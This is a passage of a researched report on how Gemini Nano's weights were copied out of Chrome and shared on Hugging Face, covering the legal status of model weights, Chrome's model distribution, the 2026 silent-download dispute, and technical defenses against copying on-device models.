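The general terms changed on 30 July 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service*, the new version directly replaced the one from May 2024 and added a passage about Google's services using network connections. The bans on copying software and reverse engineering models remain, with the same exception for what the law allows. They also appear in the Danish version from Google (2026). Neither version mentions weights.

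### The prohibited use policy

The only AI-specific document Google asked Chrome's testers to accept was its prohibited use policy, which covers how people use generative AI. In the preview guide, Baheux and colleagues listed acknowledging this policy as the first prerequisite, before installing a test version of Chrome.

Google appears to have trusted testers to acknowledge the policy. Neither the setup steps in the guide nor the sample code records that a tester has accepted anything. A person who got the model by following someone else's instructions might never have seen the policy.

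Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of 14 March 2023 was in force at the time. It forbade using the services it covered for dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, such as getting instructions for making illegal substances. Google rewrote the policy in December 2024. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said the rewrite simplified the policy without adding new policies or changing enforcement.

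The rewritten version, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), covers phishing, harassment, sexually explicit content and impersonation, among other things. It also forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment and housing, unless a human supervises them. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit far outweighs the harm.

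The rewritten policy limits what people may do with Google's AI services and does not address copying or sharing a model. It applies to generative AI "in the Google products and services that refer to this policy", so it may not cover text that someone generates by running the copied file in MediaPipe. The link to the policy under "License" on the eadx copy's card gave downloaders no rights, because the policy does not license anything.

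After the preview, Google still told developers to acknowledge the policy before using the Prompt API. That instruction was on the API's page on 21 September 2025. Google had removed it from the page by 19 May 2026, around the time the API reached ordinary web pages in Chrome 148, and had not restored it in the version published on 26 August. Google gave no reason on the page. CyberInsider reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had objected to the policy, but there is no evidence that this led to the change.

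Developers must still follow the policy where it applies. The general terms cite it as an example of the additional rules that users of particular services must follow.

### Whether copyright covers weights

If Google held copyright in the weights, it could act against anyone who copied them, including people who had never accepted its terms. It could also ask Hugging Face to remove the file. US copyright law protects original works of authorship, including computer programs, but the statute doesn't mention model weights.

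Google could argue that copyright protects Nano's weights because they are part of a program. The law defines a program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to bring about a result, and the weights determine what the computer writes. Google could also compare the weights to compiled code, which copyright covers even though a compiler, not a programmer, produces the final ones and zeros. Similarly, training produced the weights, but Google's engineers made many choices before it began, including the architecture and the training examples.

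The argument against copyright in the weights is that nobody chose them. Training produced them automatically, and the engineers could not have predicted or explained most of the results. US law requires a human author and some creativity, and effort alone is not enough. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the alphabetical listings in a phone book despite the work of collecting them. The comparison with compiled code also has a weakness, because a compiler translates instructions that a person wrote, while a model's weights are not a translation of the program that trained it. Nano's weights are even further removed from what a person wrote, since Google distilled the model from a larger one and then quantized it.

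Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation. An opponent could argue that weights are the settings of a process for predicting text.

The EU's 1996 Database Directive is another possible way to protect weights. It covers databases whose contents took a substantial investment to obtain, check or present, even if no creativity was involved. But the items in a database have to be independent of one another, and a single weight is useless without the rest. The EU Court of Justice also decided in 2004 that money spent on creating data, rather than collecting existing data, does not count toward this investment.

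Companies act as if they own copyright in weights. After people leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice over a script that downloaded them. Google releases Gemma 4 under an open-source license, which would be partly unnecessary if anyone could copy the weights freely. But a court could reject a company's claim to copyright, and the case against copyright in the numbers themselves looks stronger than the case for it, at least in the United States.

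Google would have a stronger copyright claim to text its employees wrote. The configuration file that wave-on-discord posted with the adapter may contain a prompt template, and a long enough template could be copyrightable even if the weights are not.

### Whether the file was a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, protect information if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Neither law requires the information to be creative or to have a human author.

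Google sent the file to anyone with a suitable computer and a test version of Chrome. It did not encrypt the weights or require testers to sign a confidentiality agreement. It sent later versions to users of ordinary Chrome as well. A court could therefore easily decide that Google had not taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret.

Google's best answer is that someone can have a file without understanding it. Software companies sell compiled programs to millions of customers and can still keep the source code secret, because the compiled version does not readily reveal it. The failed attempts to run QuietImpostor's converted weights support this argument. However, the argument protects the readable description of Nano's architecture and the way Google trained the model, which the copies did not reveal, and does not make the weights themselves secret.

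The way a person obtained the information matters too. Under US law, reverse engineering a lawfully obtained product is not an improper way to learn a trade secret, but breaking a duty of secrecy is. Google's terms forbid copying, which is not quite the same as requiring people to keep the file confidential. European law allows people to study and take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a legally valid duty not to acquire the secret. Google could argue that its ban on reverse engineering creates such a duty. But the ban exempts whatever the law allows, so each rule depends on the other.

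Publication weakens a trade secret claim over time, even if the first person to publish the information acted improperly. The organization that licensed DVD encryption sued people in California who had posted a program for decrypting discs. In 2004, a state appeals court refused to block further posting, partly because the information had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. Nano's weights spread on a much smaller scale, but anyone could download them.

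### What reverse engineering the law allows

The exception in Google's terms has more effect in Europe than in the United States. The EU's 2009 Software Directive gives anyone with the right to use a program further rights that a contract cannot take away. They may observe, study and test the program to work out the ideas behind it. They may also decompile it, which means turning compiled code back into a more readable form, if this is indispensable for making an independently written program work with the original.

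The right to decompile applies only if the information is not already easily available. A person may decompile only the parts they need, and may use the results only to make compatible software. A European developer might rely on this right to examine ChromeML, but it would not permit anyone to post the entire weights file, because compatibility does not require publishing a complete copy.

QuietImpostor's conversions are harder to classify. They were meant to let independent software, such as Transformers, run the model, which resembles the purpose of the EU exception. But the directive covers computer programs, and weights may not count as one. If they do not, neither the exception nor software copyright applies to them, and a developer would have less need of an exception.

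US law relies mainly on fair use, a general defense that courts apply case by case. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that a game company could copy and disassemble Sega's code because it had no other way to learn how to make compatible games. But people can give up this freedom by contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another federal appeals court enforced a software license that banned reverse engineering.

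The result for Nano could therefore depend on what "allowed" means in Google's terms. A developer would argue that the law allows anything it does not forbid, including fair use. Google would probably argue that the exception covers only rights that a contract cannot remove, since the ban would otherwise add little to existing law.

US law also forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. This rule is unlikely to apply to the copying in June 2024, because Chrome did not encrypt the weights.

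### Takedowns and enforcement

The copies on Hugging Face stayed online for months, and one may have stayed up for years. The card for *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* was still up in July 2026, two years after the first uploads, though a card can remain after someone has deleted the weights file.

Google may still have complained. It could have written privately to Hugging Face or to an uploader and been refused. Other copies may have disappeared after a complaint, and a search for surviving copies would miss them.

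In its current US terms, Google states that it does not give up its rights by failing to act immediately when someone breaks the rules. The fact that a copy of the weights has been available for two years therefore does not mean that Google accepted the copying or that downloading it is allowed.

Google's terms let it remove material from its own services, but not from Hugging Face. To get a file removed there, it would usually send a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law. A hosting company that promptly removes a file after receiving a valid notice is generally not liable for what its user posted. The sender must believe in good faith that the copy is unauthorized, and must declare under penalty of perjury that they represent the copyright owner. Google could send a notice even though it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, but an uploader who contested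 it could force Google to defend the claim in court. The procedure does not cover breach of contract or trade secret claims.

A takedown would also have achieved little, because another user could have reposted the file under a different name and Chrome was still delivering the model to anyone who turned on the flags. Google may have decided that removing a few copies of a small, free model was not worth the trouble or publicity, but it has not explained its reasoning.

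Google could still take legal action. Copyright and trade secret claims under US federal law both have a three-year time limit, which for trade secrets starts when the owner discovers the misuse or should have discovered it. California allows four years to sue for breach of a written contract. The earliest of these deadlines for the copy that wave-on-discord posted on 16 June 2024 would normally fall in June 2027.

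## How Google has distributed the model since 2024

Google moved Gemini Nano from test versions of Chrome into the regular browser after 2024, and by September 2025 it was calling Chrome the model's widest-reaching deployment. The download process has become more complicated, but it still ends with a file named `weights.bin` in the user's Chrome folder.

### Downloading on first use

According to Google's October 2025 guide to model management, Chrome normally starts the download process when a website first calls the `create()` function of an interface that needs Nano. Chrome then estimates the speed of the graphics processor by running a shader, a small graphics program. It downloads a variant of Nano with about 4 billion parameters if the processor is fast, or about 2 billion if it is slower. Some computers that meet separate requirements run the model on the main processor instead, and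 the rest get no model.

Google lists the thresholds on its Prompt API page, which it updated on 26 August 2026. A computer needs either more than 4 GB of video memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores. It also needs an unmetered connection and at least 22 GB of free disk space. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's help page for ordinary users lists a requirement of about 20 GB. The two figures may be the same limit, since 20 GB counted in powers of two is about 21.5 billion bytes. Google told Kerns that the installed models take up about 4 GB.

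If the connection drops, the download later resumes from the same point. It also resumes if the user closes Chrome and reopens it within 30 days.

None of this makes the file harder to copy. But because of the graphics test, two people who copy the model from the same version of Chrome on the same day can now get different files, both genuine, which makes copies harder to compare.

### Updates and deletion

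Chrome checks for a new model each time it starts and for new adapters every day. It keeps using the installed model while the new one downloads, then switches without a restart, although a prompt running at that moment may fail. Every update is a complete download because, according to Google, the weights can differ so much between versions that computing and applying the changes would be slow. The fingerprint file in the 2024 package suggested that Google's server might send only the changed parts, but if it ever did, it had stopped by October 2025.

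Every new base model requires a new set of adapters, so an old copy becomes more outdated with each release. The way Chrome delivers the update doesn't affect the copy.

Chrome deletes the model when free disk space falls below a threshold or when an organization's policy disables the feature. It also deletes the model if the user or computer goes 30 days without meeting other conditions, which may include using one of the interfaces. The deletion can happen mid-session, and Chrome does not download the model again until a website requests it. These rules manage disk space and apply only to Chrome's own folder, so they do not affect copies saved elsewhere.

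Chrome offers no way to stay on an older model. When Ellis (2025) asked on Google's developer forum whether a user could install an older version by hand, Thomas Steiner of Google replied that the browser handles updates itself and purposely hides the version from websites.

Google says it releases updates regularly, but the model has sometimes stayed the same for months. A reply in *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component?* (Leung, 2025) says that Chrome displayed the model as v3Nano, version 2025.06.30.1229, in August 2025. In April 2026, a commenter on ikessler's Hacker News post, *Show HN*, reported the same name and version from another computer, so a copy made in August would still have been current on that machine eight months later.

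### The file in 2026

In spring 2026, the file was in the same place as in 2024. In *Inside Chrome's / Edge's silent 4GB AI install*, Gariépy examined the stable version of Chrome 147 on Windows and found `weights.bin` in an `OptGuideOnDeviceModel` subfolder named `2025.8.8.1141`. Chrome listed the model's version as 2025.06.30.1229, so the package and the model have separate version numbers. If both numbers are dates, Google packaged a June 2025 model in August 2025.

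The folder took up 4,072 MiB (4.27 GB), and an Engadget reporter found a `weights.bin` of more than 4 GB on a Mac. Google confirmed to Ars Technica that Nano in Chrome had been around 4 GB since its debut two years earlier, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Chrome browser installs 4GB AI model w/o consent?*. That cannot be right for the first test versions, because Willison's download and the copies on Hugging Face were under 1.8 GB in the summer of 2024, and the file dejanseo posted that November was 3.17 GB.

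The contents of the package have changed little. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, from May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff lists the files that Chrome unpacked on a Mac: `weights.bin`, `manifest.json`, `on_device_model_execution_config.pb` and, in the `_metadata` folder, `verified_contents.json`. The 2024 file listing did not show what was in `_metadata`. Two more files, `adapter_cache.bin` and `encoder_cache.bin`, appeared only when the model reached its final folder. Chrome probably created them on the computer to save work later.

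There is no sign of stronger protection against copying. Hanff describes the same kind of signed package as in 2024. On the Mac, the file's permissions let only its owner read and change it. On Windows, Hanff says, users have to clear a read-only setting before they can delete the file, but that setting doesn't make the file harder to copy.

It is unclear whether Google has since changed the format inside `weights.bin` or even encrypted the file. In 2024, people ran the file in MediaPipe, which showed that it was readable, but nobody is known to have done the same with the 4 GB file.

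People have continued to upload the model. In *gemini-nano-from-chrome*, SanFengLee submitted six files to a new Hugging Face repository on 12 January 2026, without a description. The submission was a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or leave open, and other people can download the files either way. Hanff also found six files, counting the two caches, so SanFengLee may have copied the whole folder. The date suggests that the model was v3Nano, but both inferences are guesses because the submission's title gives only the number of files. The repository had two likes, compared with 102 for wave-on-discord's copy by November 2024.

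### Google's release of the engine

On 24 September 2025, Google gave developers direct access to LiteRT-LM, the engine that it says runs Nano in Chrome, on Chromebook Plus laptops and on the Pixel Watch. Until then, developers could use the engine only through simpler interfaces such as MediaPipe's. Google describes LiteRT-LM as fully open source.

In LiteRT-LM, a single "engine" holds the base model and anything else that takes up a lot of memory. Each browser feature opens a "session", which keeps its own conversation and can add its own adapter. When two tasks begin with the same instructions, the software can clone a session so that the model doesn't have to process those instructions twice. The clone shares the original's stored calculations and copies them only when it needs to change them, so cloning takes less than 10 milliseconds.

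Google released the engine so that developers could build their own software on it, but did not include Nano's weights. It also kept ChromeML closed, and *You can finally use the new Prompt API* still described ChromeML as a "binary blob" in May 2026. Chrome 147 had an experimental setting for using the LiteRT-LM runtime, so it is somewhat unclear how far the browser relied on the published engine by then.

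### Gemma's relationship to Nano

Google has also published models that share a design with newer versions of Nano. Gonzalez and Shivanna announced Gemma 3n in May 2025 and said its architecture would reach Chrome later that year through the next Nano. By August, Leung was describing Chrome's model as a Nano based on "gemini-3n", apparently a slip for Gemma 3n, and the name v3Nano fits that description.

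The sizes also fit. The larger Gemma 3n contains a smaller model that can run alone, and the two need about as much memory as ordinary models with 4 and 2 billion parameters, the sizes Google gives for Nano's variants in Chrome. The larger Gemma 3n actually has 8 billion parameters. If v3Nano has as many, its 4.27 GB folder works out to about 4.3 bits per parameter, close to the 4.4 of the June 2024 file. But an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters at 8 bits would be nearly the same size, so this supports the connection but doesn't prove it.

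Although Nano and Gemma 3n share a design, Google trained them as separate products and published only Gemma's weights. In *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, Dan Brickley argued that an open-weight model would suit the web better because outsiders could evaluate, adapt and more easily replace it. He also asked whether using Gemma would let the Prompt API become part of open-source Chromium. Baheux, of the Chrome team, did not answer directly but asked whether a shared Gemma model would meet most needs.

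A year later, Google was preparing to test that arrangement. Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model is designed to run on any* (2026) reports that Google had released the first Gemma 4 models in April 2026. The Chrome preview program that Baheux and colleagues documented in 2024 now has a separate guide for trying Gemma 4 with the built-in interfaces. In June, PiunikaWeb could not confirm that the Gemma 4 setting in Canary worked, because Chrome still listed the model as "downloadable".

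If Chrome adopts Gemma 4 with the weights Google has already published, there will be little reason to copy the file out of the browser. There would be more reason to copy it if Google had trained the model further for Chrome.

For now, desktop Chrome ships Gemini Nano, as Google states on the Prompt API page it updated in August 2026. In its post about the I/O conference in May, Google originally wrote that Chrome 148 "uses Gemini Nano", but by September it had changed this to "a foundation model". The new wording is consistent with a switch to Gemma, but also with Steiner's long-held view that developers should not depend on a particular model. Google has not explained the edit.

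The same post introduced Gemma 197M, a much smaller model for tasks such as summarizing text on less powerful computers. In *More details on the Gemma 197M model behind the Summarizer API?*, Touati (2026) could not find a public version and asked whether Google would publish more about it. Baheux offered to ask the engineers but made no promise. The Gemma name therefore no longer guarantees that anyone can download the weights.

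Bogadi says the Chrome team is building an Android version of the Prompt API that uses the operating system's own model. If so, Chrome on Android would not need its own `weights.bin`.

### The dispute over silent downloads

In May 2026, `weights.bin` became the subject of a public argument about consent and disk space. Hanff complained that Chrome had put the file on people's computers without asking.

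Hanff had created a fresh Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for an automated privacy audit. The audit software opened web pages and waited five minutes on each, and nobody typed or clicked anything. A few days later the profile contained 4 GB of model weights. Hanff used macOS's log of file changes to reconstruct what had happened. Chrome created the model's folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April, unpacked the download about eight minutes later, and moved the weights into place at 16:53:22. At about the same time, Chrome registered four smaller models, which Hanff says are for checking text and routing prompts.

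This is hard to reconcile with a download that waits for first use. A website normally cannot start the download through `create()` without a click or key press, and this profile had received neither. The one exception Google documents is a new profile with scam detection active, where a website may trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff also found that a feature called `OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload` was switched on in the profile, which is evidence of a more direct trigger.

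Later reporting supports Hanff on this point. In June, Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* described a proposed code change that would make the background download wait for a sign that the user uses AI features. The outlet said that under the existing code, every eligible device got the model. The change was still in review and left the older download route in the code.

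Hanff also found that one rollout controlled both the background download and the settings section for on-device AI, and concluded that the installation begins before users have anywhere to refuse it. The shared rollout shows only that the two arrived together, but a person who learned of the setting after the download had no chance to decide beforehand.

The legal argument rests mainly on the EU's ePrivacy Directive. It requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. Hanff considers the download a direct breach because Chrome works without the model. Google could reply that scam detection is part of the browser people chose, though the "strictly necessary" test is hard to meet. Gariépy rightly describes the breach as an allegation and not a court ruling.

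Gariépy's computer had downloaded the model but recorded little use of it. Of twelve features that could call the model, only scam detection had any recorded use, in July 2025. Gariépy concluded from this that the model had run exactly once, but a single timestamp may show only the most recent use.

Hanff's estimate of the carbon emissions drew on three assumptions: the size of the file, the energy needed to send each gigabyte, and the emissions from each unit of electricity. For one computer, the calculation is:

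```
4 GB × 0.06 kWh per GB         = 0.24 kWh
0.24 kWh × 0.25 kg CO2e per kWh = 0.06 kg CO2e
```

CO2e expresses all greenhouse gases as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The electricity is about what a 60-watt laptop uses in four hours. Google does not publish how many computers receive the model, so Hanff multiplied the emissions per device by three illustrative numbers of devices. One hundred million devices would give 6,000 tonnes of CO2e, 500 million would give 30,000, and a billion would give 60,000.

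The other inputs are also uncertain. Hanff cites 0.04 to 0.10 kWh per gigabyte, and about 0.10 to over 0.70 kg per kilowatt-hour, depending on the country's power supply. The lowest figures give 0.016 kg per download and the highest give 0.28 kg, more than 17 times as much. Network equipment uses much of its power even when idle, so an average per gigabyte probably overstates what one more download adds. Hanff also left out repeat downloads, later updates and the electricity needed to run the model, which would raise the total.

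Google responded on 6 May in a statement to Android Authority, reported in *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). It said that it had offered Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model supports scam detection and developer interfaces without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes the model when a device is low on resources. It also said that in February it had begun rolling out a Chrome setting to turn off and remove the model. The reporter could not find that setting in Chrome on a Mac.

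The switch seems to be older than the dispute, because TechRadar had already reported it in Canary, a test version of Chrome. That did not help people whose ordinary Chrome lacked the switch. *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome* shows that the setting is on by default. Deleting the files by hand does not stop Chrome from downloading them again. According to Kerns, turning off "On-device AI" under System removes the models and prevents their return.

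An earlier description of the switch said that the models ran "without sending your data to Google servers". In a later post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff criticized Google for quietly dropping those words. The original wording was already incomplete, because scam detection sends data to Google for users with Enhanced Protection.

### Whether Google reacted to the copying

By August 2025, Google had removed the entry "Optimization Guide On Device Model" from Chrome's internal list of components, which could look like an attempt to hide the model. In June 2024, xxxinsxxx had told readers to use that entry. Leung could not find it in August 2025, and Steiner confirmed that Google had removed it.

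However, Google had moved the information to a different internal page, which is more helpful to someone who wants the file. On Gariépy's computer, the page displayed the model's name, version and size, and the full path to its folder. Users may first have to enable Chrome's internal debugging pages, but Google probably wasn't trying to conceal the weights, since it displayed their location.

The other changes have ordinary explanations. Complete updates avoid slow calculations on very large files, deletion frees disk space, and the graphics test matches the model to the computer. Google presented LiteRT-LM and Gemma 3n as tools for developers. The off switch is for people who do not want the model, and it does not stop anyone who wants to keep a copy.

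Google has not mentioned the Hugging Face uploads in any of its public explanations, and no change to how Chrome distributes Nano can be shown to be a response to the 2024 copying. Google may have discussed the uploads privately, and a decision to do nothing would not be visible in the browser.

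## What can protect a model that a browser carries

Google could have encrypted Nano, stored it in a private format or tied it to secure hardware. Researchers have tested defenses like these, mostly on phones and small computers. The simpler ones slow copying but don't prevent it. Stronger protection needs hardware that many Chrome users do not have.

### Why a browser is a hard place for a secret

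A company that ships a secret model has to protect it from the owner of the machine it runs on, whereas most computer security protects the owner from other people. The owner can read the files on the machine and, with administrator rights, inspect the memory of running programs.

The weights have to be readable when the model runs, because the software multiplies its input by nearly all of them to produce each token. The software in browsers that is meant to stop people from copying films has a similar weakness. Streaming services often send lower-quality video to computers without hardware protection because they do not trust software protection alone.

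The computers that run Chrome have no common way to hide a running program from the machine's owner. Google's *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API* (2026) lists Windows, macOS, Linux and Chromebook Plus laptops as supported, and their processors and graphics chips come from several manufacturers. Intel dropped SGX, its system for running protected code, from its consumer processors in the early 2020s. Nvidia sells graphics processors with similar protection, but mainly for data centers. If a defense worked on only some computers, Google would have to withhold the model from the rest or send them an unprotected copy, and one such copy is enough for someone to upload the model to Hugging Face.

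### Encrypting the file

Chrome's package was signed but readable, so the copied file worked in MediaPipe straight away. Encrypting the file would have prevented that, but Chrome needs the key to run the model, and a user who controls the computer can get at whatever Chrome decrypts.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how well encryption protected models in phone apps. The researchers collected 46,753 popular Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. To tell which files were encrypted, the researchers measured each file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files scored close to 8, and unencrypted models typically between 3.5 and 7.5.

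They then ran apps that had encrypted models and looked for the decrypted versions in memory. They kept the technique simple to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no exceptional skill. They report extracting models from 66% of the apps that protected their models, but they also report that the 18 distinct models they extracted affected 347 apps, or 43% of that group. The higher figure probably covers only the apps whose memory they searched. Some developers had encrypted their models several times or encrypted the code as well, but the readable model still appeared in memory.

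Those apps mostly used small models for jobs such as recognizing faces and bank cards, so the percentages are a poor guide to language models today. But the weakness remains, and Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) cite it in *TZ-LLM* as the reason that encrypting a language model's file is not enough.

Encryption adds little delay. On the small computer that Wang and colleagues used, decrypting 8 GB took 0.9 seconds, so decrypting a 4.27 GB Nano would take about half a second. Encryption would use more memory, though, because Chrome reads parts of the file from disk as needed, which works only if the file is already in a usable form.

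Encryption would also have strengthened Google's legal position by bringing in the US ban on bypassing access controls, if copyright covers the weights.

### Using a private format

A format that only ChromeML could read would have kept the June 2024 file from running in MediaPipe. Sun and colleagues did not count this kind of disguise as protection. They write that it can make a model harder to understand, but an attacker can still reuse the model. Chrome delivers the library that reads the file, and dejanseo posted a copy of that library too.

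But keeping Nano's architecture secret did limit what people could do with the model. The secrecy delayed QuietImpostor's conversions, and so did more to prevent fine-tuning than any feature of the file.

With a private format, Google would lose some of the benefit of using one engine for Nano and its open models. The format would also protect the weights less as programmers studied the compiled library, and Google would have to keep changing it to restore the protection.

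### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer's hardware, with memory that the ordinary operating system cannot read. It can keep a model secret even from someone with administrator rights. Many phones have one called TrustZone, designed by the chip company Arm, but its usual software is meant for jobs that need little memory.

Wang and colleagues ran whole language models in TrustZone on an Orange Pi, a single-board computer with a Rockchip processor. The model file stays encrypted in storage. When a prompt arrives, the TEE takes over some of the computer's memory, loads the weights into it and decrypts them there.

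A simple version of this was far too slow. With an 8-bit copy of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, preparing the model delayed the first token by 11.6 seconds. Processing a 512-token prompt on the CPU took 164 seconds.

The researchers shortened the wait in two ways. A model uses its weights in a predictable order, so their system computes with the early layers while it decrypts the later ones. It also uses the board's neural processing unit, a chip for AI calculations. A small driver in the TEE, about 1,000 lines long, starts the protected jobs on this chip. The ordinary operating system's driver, estimated at over 60,000 lines with the code it depends on, handles the rest without access to the weights.

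They compared the protected system with an unprotected one that also loaded the model in stages. Across models and tests, the protected system took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first token. After that, it generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

Delays that small would be acceptable in a product. The design does not protect against physical attacks on the memory or against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. But someone who only wanted a free small model would probably not go to the trouble of either attack.

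The main obstacle for Chrome is that a browser cannot change the operating system and the TEE's software on someone else's laptop, as Wang and colleagues could on their board. Google would have a better chance on its own Pixel phones and on Chromebooks, where it has more control over the system.

Newer hardware could make large programs easier to protect. *AgenTEE* (2026), a paper on running AI agents securely on users' devices, describes Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which can protect entire virtual machines. The paper also treats an agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, as confidential. Chrome's prompt templates are comparable, and Island and Petrovic read some of them from files on disk.

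### Protecting only part of the model

Secure hardware often has too little memory or computing power for a whole model. According to *MirageNet* (2026), only a minimal sensitive part should go inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), while most of the model stays outside for speed. The paper's security analysis assumes that an attacker can see everything outside the TEE and knows how the protection works. The aim is to make the valuable part hard to recover.

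One approach is to disguise the weights outside the TEE and let the TEE correct the results. In a very simple version, the TEE keeps a secret number for each row of a matrix:

```
real row:          (2, −1)
secret number:     3
row on disk:       (6, −3)
input:             (4, 1)
graphics chip:     6×4 + (−3)×1 = 21
TEE's correction:  21 ÷ 3 = 7
real result:       2×4 + (−1)×1 = 7
```

The graphics processor does the heavy multiplication without having the real row, and the TEE does a single division. This disguise is too weak to use because the numbers in the row keep their proportions. Real schemes use more complicated transformations.

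Even those schemes can fail. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports breaking one called ArrowCloak by using patterns that remained in the disguised weights. Wang and colleagues also warn that attackers can weaken such schemes using publicly available models. This could be a problem for Google, which describes its open Gemma 4 as the foundation of the next Nano. The more the two models resemble each other, the more an attacker could learn about Nano's hidden weights from Gemma's public ones.

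Many of these disguises also don't work with quantization, because the transformed weights no longer fit the few values that a 4-bit number can take. If Google had to store Nano at 16 bits, the file would be about four times as large. Wang and colleagues cite one scheme that avoids this conflict by accounting for both the disguise and the quantization during training, which adds work for the developer.

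Google could instead keep a small essential part of the model on its own servers. A copy of the rest would be incomplete, and Google could limit requests or block an account. But if every token required a 50-millisecond exchange with the server, the model could produce at most 20 tokens per second, an eighth of the speed of Gemma 4's smaller version on a recent MacBook Pro. Nano would also stop working offline, Google would have to pay for the servers, and the intermediate results sent to them could reveal something about the user's text.

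Splitting a feature this way is easier than splitting a model, and Chrome already does it for scam detection.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares cryptographic methods, changes to the model itself and TEEs as ways to protect models in the cloud, where the attacker might be the cloud company or another customer. It concludes that only TEEs are currently practical. Homomorphic encryption, a cryptographic method that lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, might avoid the need for secure hardware, but it would have an additional problem in a browser. The model's reply would come out encrypted, and the key for reading it would also decrypt the weights, so Google would have to keep that key on a server.

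Anyone can still question a protected model and could train an imitation on its answers. Google's terms forbid this, but Google cannot rely on a server to count the questions put to a model that works offline. Attackers can also keep testing inputs that might fool the model, such as scam pages in Chrome's case. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 research papers on attacks and defenses for models on devices. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defense papers dealt with theft of intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs designed to mislead a model, but none of the defense papers did.

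### Marks that identify copies

Google could make tiny changes to the weights in each user's file so that a copy posted online could be traced to the computer it came from. This would not stop anyone from copying the file, but it might deter people who feared being found.

Nano-2 has 3.25 billion weights, which leaves plenty of room for a mark unique to each copy. Thirty-three yes-or-no changes are enough to give more than eight billion files different patterns. Distributing the marked files would be harder, because Google can currently sign one package and send it to many computers, while individual marks would require a separate multi-gigabyte file for each computer. If Chrome added the mark after the download, a user could try to copy the unmarked file first.

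Two people could also compare their files to find the differences and change them. Fine-tuning or further quantization might damage the mark, although a conversion like QuietImpostor's should preserve it. Even an intact mark might not identify a person, because it would identify a browser installation and Chrome does not require users to sign in.

Putting the same mark in every file would take much less work. It could not show who had posted a copy, but it might show that a renamed or altered model came from Nano. If Google had published a way to detect the mark, the people on Hugging Face who doubted the file could have checked it. A matching hash was already enough to identify an unaltered copy, however.

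Watermarks in a model's text can show that a model wrote a passage, but not who copied its weights. Microsoft is adding them to its Aion Instruct model to meet some regions' requirements for identifying AI-written text, according to *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026). With many text watermarks, the software that chooses each token adds the mark, so someone running the same weights in other software could leave it out.

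### Choosing a model the company can afford to lose

The most dependable defense is to put on users' computers only a model whose copying would do little harm. Google has not said whether it chose Nano for this reason, but it was already giving away similar models when people copied the file. It also kept its larger Gemini models and the more precise version of Nano's weights on its own systems.

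Companies that sell on-device models have more to lose. Many of the models that Sun and colleagues extracted were commercial products for checking faces or identity documents. A competitor could use a copy to avoid the cost of developing its own model, and a criminal could study one to get past an identity check. Sun and colleagues estimated that the losses could reach millions of dollars.

The value of the weights also determines which attackers a company should prepare for. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND addresses this question for the most advanced models. Irregular, a security company run by one of the report's authors, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct methods of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The report sets out five levels of security. According to *Security*,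 a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, level 1 is for amateur attempts, level 3 for organized cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 for a state that has made the weights a priority target.

RAND's security levels are for weights that a company keeps on its own systems, so they do not really fit Nano, which Chrome had already delivered to users' computers. Copying it did not require breaking into Google. Encryption might have kept out casual users, and a well-designed trusted execution environment could resist a skilled computer owner. A state with a laboratory might defeat both, but would have little reason to do so while Google was giving away the weights of its Gemma models.

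This approach also requires a company to keep a model out of its browser if the model's weights contain private training data or give dangerous abilities to anyone who runs them.

### What other browsers ship

Other browser makers avoid the problem of copying by using models with published weights.

| Browser | Local language models | Published weights | Prompt API for websites |
|---|---|---|---|
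| Chrome | Gemini Nano, about 2 or 4 billion parameters | No | Yes, since Chrome 148 |
| Edge, 2025 | Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Yes | Test versions only |
| Edge, since November 2026 | Aion Instruct, 2.3 billion | Yes | Trial for registered sites |
| Firefox | Smaller models for particular tasks | Yes | No |

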